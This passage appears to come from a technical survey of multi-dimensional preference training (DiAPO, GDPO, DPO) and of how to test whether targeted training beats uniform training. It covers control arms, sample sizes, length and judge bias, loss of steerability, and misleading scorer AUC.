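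$$R = (1-\rho)\,R_{\text{fixed}} + \rho\,R_{\text{adaptive}}$$

Suppose two equally important dimensions have θ = 0.9 and θ = 0.6, with ε = 0.05, p = 1 and ω = 1 for both. The middle factors are 0.15 and 0.45, so the adaptive weights are 0.25 and 0.75. With ρ = 0.3, the value that worked best, the applied weights are 0.425 and 0.575. If the second dimension were far too hard on a particular task and its ω fell to 0.2, the applied weights would become about 0.54 and 0.46.

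Starting from a fine-tuned Qwen3.5-9B, the researchers compared DiAPO with GRPO at fixed weights. A scenario passes if both participants score at least 0.95:

| Setting | Average score, GRPO | Average score, DiAPO | Scenarios passed, GRPO | Scenarios passed, DiAPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday chat | 0.973 | 0.980 | 36 of 50 | 38 of 50 |
| Long conversations in character | 0.982 | 0.993 | 37 of 50 | 46 of 50 |
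| Chat in games | 0.988 | 0.993 | 52 of 59 | 57 of 59 |

DiAPO scores highest throughout, but fine-tuning and ordinary GRPO had already produced most of the improvement. In the long conversations, fine-tuning raised the original model's average score from 0.212 to 0.728. The table uses each method's best checkpoint in each setting, which makes small differences less reliable.

The evidence that the adaptive weights cause the gain is even weaker. On everyday chat, using only the factor for weak dimensions gave 34 passes and using only ω gave 35, both below GRPO's 36. Raising ρ to 0.5 or 0.7 lowered the average score to about 0.974, almost the same as with fixed weights.

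DiAPO adds the weighted rewards before normalizing them, so differences in scale between the rewards can still distort its weights. A developer could combine it with GDPO, but the AnthroDial experiments don't test the combination.

### What carries over to DPO

The two-response case carries over to DPO almost directly, because a DPO label based on the total reward also leaves out how far one response leads the other. For a pair, GDPO gives each response an advantage proportional to the summed weights of the dimensions it wins minus those of the dimensions it loses. At the first training step, a weighted sum of DPO losses pushes toward a response in proportion to the same difference, so DPO already has a counterpart to GDPO for pairs.

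When a developer averages dimension scores to choose a label, dimensions with larger scales also count for more. Standardizing the scores on each dimension first would correct this, though it could magnify noise in a dimension that barely varies. A developer could adapt the conditioned reward just as easily, by letting brevity decide the label only when both responses are correct.

The reported gains don't carry over to DPO, because all these comparisons are between forms of reinforcement learning. GRPO became unstable when total rewards nearly tied, but DPO doesn't use a group standard deviation, so it can't become unstable for the same reason. The gap between two fixed responses on a dimension also stays the same however well the model learns that dimension, whereas newly sampled responses may all come to earn the same reward. To change weights as DiAPO does, a developer using DPO would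 need to sample and score new responses from time to time, which would give up part of what DPO saves by training on fixed pairs.

### Paying for scores

Reinforcement learning requires a working scorer for every dimension throughout training. BalCapRL's dataset has about 90,000 images and the model generates eight captions for each, so one pass through the data requires judging about 720,000 captions. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, training the 3-billion-parameter model took about 37 hours on eight B200 GPUs. Ye and colleagues called a judge directly to avoid training separate reward models, and they acknowledge that this adds delay and cost.

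The roughly 256,000 responses in UltraFeedback were rated once, and researchers have reused the ratings for years. To try five weight vectors, a developer can rebuild the labels from the stored scores and train five DPO models without collecting more ratings. With reinforcement learning, the developer has to generate and score responses again for every new weight vector.

The difference is much smaller when a simple rule can score the dimension. At GDPO's stated settings, a mathematics run generates about 4 million responses, but scoring each one takes only an answer check and a token count. If experts have to check every claim for truthfulness, however, they can label a few thousand pairs for DPO but can't keep up with the thousands of new responses the model writes at each step.

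## Testing whether targeted training beat uniform training

A model that becomes more truthful after targeted training may have improved for reasons unrelated to the targeting. In *Decomposing the Delta*, DPO improved a model's performance in mathematics even when the researchers labeled wrong answers as preferred over right ones. To attribute an improvement to the targeting, a developer needs comparison models trained the same way except for the targeting.

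### Five versions of one model

Suppose a developer has 5,000 prompts with four responses each. A judge model has scored every response on truthfulness, helpfulness, instruction following and honesty, and has also given it a separate overall score. Four responses make six possible pairs. For each prompt, the targeted method takes the pair with the widest truthfulness gap and marks the more truthful response as chosen. A fair test would compare five versions of the model, which experimenters call arms:

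| Arm | Pairs | Chosen response | Rival explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | None | None | The model was already this truthful |
| Overall labels | Same as targeted | Higher overall score | Any preference training on these pairs would do |
| Random subset | One random pair per prompt | More truthful | Any 5,000 pairs would do |
| Equal weights | Same as targeted | Higher mean of the four scores | Detailed scores make better labels, whatever the weights |
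| Targeted | Widest truthfulness gap | More truthful | |

The four trained arms use the same prompts and the same number of pairs, so they also take the same number of steps. If two responses tie under any labelling rule, the developer should drop that prompt from every arm. Some methods also discard prompts with narrow gaps. The random arm then has to draw from the full pool, so only the number of pairs can match.

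The equal-weights arm should combine the dimensions the same way the targeted arm does. If targeting puts weights into the loss, the equal-weights arm should use that loss with weights of 0.25 each.

Here are some invented results:

| Arm | Truthfulness | Helpfulness | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 60 | 70 | 200 |
| Overall labels | 64 | 75 | 240 |
| Random subset | 66 | 71 | 205 |
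| Equal weights | 67 | 75 | 235 |
| Targeted | 69 | 72 | 210 |

Favouring truthfulness added 2 points beyond the gain from equal weights, and it reduced helpfulness by 3 points. A paper could accurately report a gain of 5 points over ordinary preference training, or 9 over the starting model, but equal weights provide 3 of those 5 points.

Before paying for any of this, the developer should count how many labels differ between the targeted and equal-weights arms. A truthfulness gap of 3 adds 0.75 to the gap in the mean, so the label changes only if the other three gaps sum to less than −3. If only 250 of the 5,000 labels differ, the two models train on nearly the same data, and a tie between them is weak evidence about the effect of targeting.

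The random arm is also flawed, because its chosen responses are worse on average. The targeted arm always includes the most truthful of the four responses, but a random pair includes it only half the time. If Pan and colleagues are right that good chosen responses are important, this difference alone could make the random arm perform worse. A stricter control would keep the targeted arm's chosen responses and draw each rejected response at random from the other three.

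Selection can also change how hard the pairs are to learn from. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) selects pairs by the gap between the implicit rewards of their two responses, regardless of preference dimension, and reports better results than selection by margin. Training on pairs selected for truthfulness might therefore beat uniform training because the pairs' difficulty suits the model. The developer can check this by comparing the implicit reward gaps in each arm, using a model that has already had some DPO training, because every gap is 0 at the start of training.

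### Matching the tuning

Zhang and colleagues provide a good example of matched arms. They varied only the rule for picking pairs, and every arm used the same sequence of prompts, warm-up data, DPO settings, and kind of model to predict dimension scores.

Identical settings can still favour one arm, since the best β for one set of pairs may be poor for another, and β mattered more than the method in the 2D-DPO experiments. It's fairer to give every arm the same number of attempts. For example, the developer could try the same four values of β and two learning rates in each arm, pick the best combination on validation prompts, and run the final test once on different prompts. The developer should also use the same rule to pick the checkpoint in every arm. Reporting the best of 18 checkpoints for one arm and the last checkpoint for another gives the first an advantage unrelated to its training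 data.

### How many comparisons

To compare two arms directly, a judge sees both models' answers to each prompt and picks the better one. If the models are equally good, each should win about 50% of the time. Suppose the targeted model's true win rate is 55%. The number of comparisons needed to detect this is roughly

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5} + 0.84\sqrt{0.55 \times 0.45}}{0.55 - 0.50}\right)^2 \approx 780$$

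The 1.96 sets the chance of finding a difference when the models are equal at 5%. The 0.84 sets the power, the chance of detecting a true win rate of 55%, at 80%.

The number of comparisons needed rises quickly as the true win rate gets closer to 50%. Detecting a true win rate of 60% takes about 190 comparisons, and detecting 52% takes about 4,900. RACO's percentages on BeaverTails were consistent with 166 judgments, enough to detect a win rate of about 61% with the same power.

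The 780 comparisons should come from 780 different prompts, because repeated answers to one prompt add much less information than answers to new prompts. Ties don't count toward the 780, so if the judge calls a tie 20% of the time, the developer needs about 980 prompts. Comparing the targeted model with all four other arms creates four chances of a false alarm, and dividing the 5% false-alarm rate equally among them raises the requirement to about 1,110 decided comparisons for each. A developer who names one main comparison in advance, preferably with the equal-weights arm, needs only 780 for it.

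More prompts don't reduce the variation between training runs. Suppose that retraining an arm with a new random seed changes its truthfulness score by a standard deviation of 2 points. The difference between two single runs then has a standard deviation of 2.8 points, so the 2-point lead in the invented results could easily be chance. With three runs per arm, the difference between the arms' averages has a standard deviation of 1.6 points, which is still too large to be confident in a 2-point lead.

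### Measuring the target and everything else

Each arm's model should answer the same held-out prompts, and a judge should score these answers, rather than fixed pairs, on every dimension in separate calls. The untargeted dimensions matter as much as the targeted one, because losses can occur even where no label opposed the earlier behaviour, as SPO's marker experiment showed for sequential training.

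Length needs its own check. One way is to fit a logistic regression to the judge's choices:

$$P(\text{targeted model wins}) = \sigma\big(a + b \times \text{extra words}/100\big)$$

Here "extra words" is the length of the targeted model's answer minus that of the other model's answer, and σ(a) estimates the win rate at equal length. Suppose b is 0.4 and the targeted model's answers average 80 words longer. Length alone would then produce a win rate of about 58%, so an observed 58% would be no evidence of better content. The estimate works only if the difference in length varies between prompts. The adjustment is also unsuitable when brevity is the target, because it would remove the effect the developer wanted.

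General ability tests, such as MMLU and IFEval, can reveal damage that a judge of everyday answers might miss.

The judge that scores the results should be different from the one that selected the training pairs, because the model may have learned only that judge's habits. Tu and colleagues used the same judge for both in their tests of MINT. Using a judge from another developer reduces this problem but doesn't remove it, because language models can share a preference for fluent or confident text. The developer can estimate how much of the problem remains by asking people to score a few hundred answers without showing them the judge's scores or which arm each answer came from.

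### Training on one dimension or several

A model trained on one dimension may do well on it and poorly everywhere else. In *Meet Dynamic Individual Preferences*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this with 4,652 everyday decisions on four dimensions: risk, competition, delayed reward and intuition. Each dimension has two opposing sides, such as risk-taking and caution. The prompt describes one side, and the model has to pick an option that fits it.

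Specialist models, each trained on 1,000 examples from a single dimension, had the best accuracy on that dimension but generalized poorly to the others. Models trained on a mixture were slightly less accurate on each specialist's own dimension, but their accuracy was much more even across all four. The smaller mixture ("1k") had about the same average accuracy as the specialists, and a larger one ("4k") had a higher average.

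It is unclear whether these runs had equal amounts of data. The 1k and 4k in the figure are more likely total numbers of examples, although the caption describes them as numbers per dimension. Four dimensions with 4,000 examples each would require 16,000, far more than the dataset contains. If the numbers are totals, the smaller mixture matched the specialists with only about 250 examples per dimension, which would be a stronger result for mixed training than the caption implies.

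Those runs used the paper's own method, a supervised loss that trains on both sides of a dimension together. The paper also includes DPO models that trained on one side or on both. In the table below, side A is the paper's positive side, such as risk-taking, and side B is its opposite. Each cell gives the percentage of correct choices when the prompt asked for side A, then when it asked for side B:

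| DPO training | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.3 / 63.5 | 57.9 / 74.1 | 48.3 / 55.5 |
| Side A only | 75.4 / 44.8 | 65.1 / 70.0 | 72.2 / 84.8 |
| Side B only | 27.5 / 79.7 | 35.8 / 77.3 | 89.3 / 79.5 |
| Both sides | 77.8 / 73.9 | 72.2 / 74.4 | 88.5 / 85.5 |

On both Qwen models, training on one side made the model worse at following a request for the other. The 3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on side A fell from 48.3% to 27.5% after training on side B. Training on both sides avoided this, with little loss of accuracy on either. Each one-sided Llama model did better on the side it hadn't trained on, which looks odd, and the two rows may be swapped. On a second dataset, which covered sycophancy, short-sightedness and made-up facts, one-sided DPO on Llama showed the same pattern as on Qwen.

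Wang and colleagues conclude that their paired method beats DPO. With both sides in the training data, its average accuracy was higher by 9.2 points on the smaller Qwen model and by less than 2 points on the other two models. However, the supervised runs lasted three epochs and the DPO runs ten, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the loss.

The paper's test of general ability showed a small loss in one of the three models, Llama. The original Llama scored 68.0% on MMLU, and all six versions trained on both sides of a single dimension scored 0.2 to 2.2 points lower. The paper reports no significant effect on MMLU, which is fair for Qwen2.5-7B but generous for Llama.

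A GPT-4o judge scored the open-ended answers. People reviewed a sample of its scores and accepted 83% as reasonable. They also noticed that the judge gave slightly higher scores to fluent answers that didn't fully match the requested preference.

### Losing the ability to follow the opposite instruction

A model trained to be brief should still write a long answer when asked, but none of the usual tests would show whether it can. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer, 2026) directly measured the loss of this kind of ability.

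The researchers used CDEval, a set of 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. Each question has two options, which represent opposite poles of one of six cultural dimensions. The researchers trained a separate model toward each pole and tested it on held-out questions in three ways. In the default test, they gave no instruction and recorded how often the model chose the trained pole. In the steering test, they told the model to follow one pole and then the other, and counted a question only if the model complied both times. In the recognition test, they described a pole and asked the model which option matched it, again for both poles.

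For the DPO runs, they took GPT-4.1 mini and trained it on 438 preference pairs per dimension, made from 219 questions with the options in both orders. The chosen answer always came from the same pole. They trained for three epochs at each of four values of β: 2, 0.5, 0.2 and 0.05. (The paper reports the reciprocals, so its β of 20 is 0.05 in DPO's usual notation.)

β sets the penalty for moving away from the reference model. At every value of β, the models chose the trained pole almost all the time by default, so that result alone gives no reason to prefer one setting. But steering and recognition stayed above 80% with β at 2 and fell below 25% with β at 0.05. Weakening the penalty brought almost no visible gain on the target and caused most of the loss in steering and recognition.

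Supervised fine-tuning caused an even larger loss. These are averages over 12 Llama-3.1 models, one for each pole:

| Test | Before training | After training toward one pole | After recognition training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the trained pole by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Recognized both poles | 76% | 11% | 94% |
| Followed both instructions | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |

The last column shows the results of repairing the damaged models by training them only on questions about which option matched a described pole. This restored steering almost completely and left most of the default in place, although in one of the 12 models the default fell to 35%. Recognition and steering prompts have similar wording, so some of the recovery may be transfer between similar tasks. The result still suggests that a developer can keep a trained default without losing the ability to steer the model away from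 it.

The effect carried over to questions about work and family, which the training data had left out. It was much weaker in free text. When a judge rated written answers from 1 to 7 for how well they followed an instruction against the trained pole, the average fell from 6.28 to 5.12, which is still on the requested side of neutral. At one checkpoint, the models picked the trained option on almost every question whatever the instruction, yet could still argue for the opposite view in writing. A multiple-choice test alone would have greatly overstated how much the models had lost the ability to follow such instructions.

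Including disagreement in the labels didn't necessarily preserve the minority view. In reinforcement learning runs, Dierking and colleagues switched the preferred answer on a quarter of the questions used to train the reward model. The reward model still favoured the majority's pole on nearly every question, and at the strongest training setting the language model chose that pole 93% of the time. With a 55/45 split in the labels, it chose the majority's pole 70% of the time.

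The experiments ran each setting once and had no uniform-training arm, so they don't show that targeted training does more harm than ordinary preference training. Their labels were also more one-sided than most developers would use. The concern doesn't apply equally to all dimensions, since few people want a truthful model to say false things on request. But for brevity, tone or level of detail, a fair test should include prompts that ask for the opposite of what training favoured. Targeted training has an off-target effect if it makes the model briefer by default but also makes it ignore "explain this in detail" more often than the equal-weights model does.

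### When a good scorer appears to fail

Successful training can make the scorer for the target dimension harder to check. Cieślak and Łubiński show that the model's improvement can make the scorer appear to have stopped working.

Suppose an answer succeeds only if its format and result are both right. A developer checks a format scorer by measuring how well it separates successes from failures. The usual measure is AUC, the chance that the scorer ranks a random success above a random failure, with ties counting as half. AUC is 1 for perfect ranking and 0.5 for guessing.

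Some failures have the wrong format, and the scorer should rank these below the successes. Others have the right format but the wrong result, and a format scorer has no reason to rank them lower. If q is the share of failures with the right format, then

$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}$$

A_own is the AUC for separating successes from answers with the wrong format, and A_cross is the AUC for separating successes from failures with the right format. As the model learns the format, q approaches 1, and the overall AUC depends almost entirely on failures that the scorer was not meant to detect.

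This happened when they used DPO to train a Qwen2.5 model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, where answers had to appear in a box:

| | Before DPO | After DPO |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in the right format | 42% | 98% |
| Answers with both format and result right | 30% | 65% |
| q | 0.16 | 0.96 |
| A_own | 0.997 | 0.995 |
| A_cross | 0.507 | 0.489 |
| AUC against overall success | 0.919 | 0.506 |

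The scorer still detects a wrong format about as well as before, although the last row makes it look useless. A perfect format scorer would show the same fall in AUC. With A_own = 1 and A_cross = 0.5, its AUC would be 1 − q/2, which drops from 0.92 to 0.52 as q rises.

Overall AUC can even be higher for the worse of two scorers. In the engine-design task, the learned scorer for feasibility had A_own = 0.966 and A_cross = 0.519, while an exact check had 1 and 0.5. The learned scorer makes more mistakes about feasibility, but it happens to capture a little information about mass, the other requirement. Its overall AUC is therefore higher whenever q is above 0.64. After training, q was 0.97, and the measured overall AUC was 0.532 for the learned scorer and 0.515 for the exact check.

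A developer who trusts the overall figure may then retrain a scorer that was working. Cieślak and Łubiński tested the consequences on a task in which models design programs to analyse heart recordings within strict limits on time and memory. The original scorer detected violations of those limits perfectly, with an AUC of 1.000. Retraining it on the improved model's outputs, with overall success as the label, lowered the AUC to between 0.52 and 0.91 in all four settings. When the retrained scorers filtered sets of 16 candidate designs, more of the selected designs broke the limits.

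Even with the correct labels, those for the limits themselves, retraining lowered the AUC to 0.765 in one of the four settings because the improved model's outputs contained too few violations to learn from. Adding back designs from the original model, which broke the limits more often, kept the AUC at 1.000 in every setting. The scorers were small and judged a property that a program can check exactly, so the size of the harm may differ for a language model that judges truthfulness.

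This can be fixed by testing a scorer on failures of its own dimension. For a truthfulness judge, that means comparing fully good answers with answers that contain false claims, and leaving out answers that failed for other reasons. Failures of the trained dimension are rare after successful training, so finding enough of them takes more labeling. In the GSM8K example, the share of failures with the wrong format fell from 84% before training to about 4% after. To find 100 of them, a developer would need to label about 120 failed answers before training and around 2,500 after.

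If the developer keeps the starting model's answers from the five-arm test, they can supply these failures with no extra work. For truthfulness, the developer can also insert false claims into good answers. But old or artificial errors may be easier to detect than those that survive training. In one of Cieślak and Łubiński's checks, A_own fell from 0.965 to 0.821 when the scorer moved to a different set of candidates. The test should therefore also include any failures the trained model still produces.
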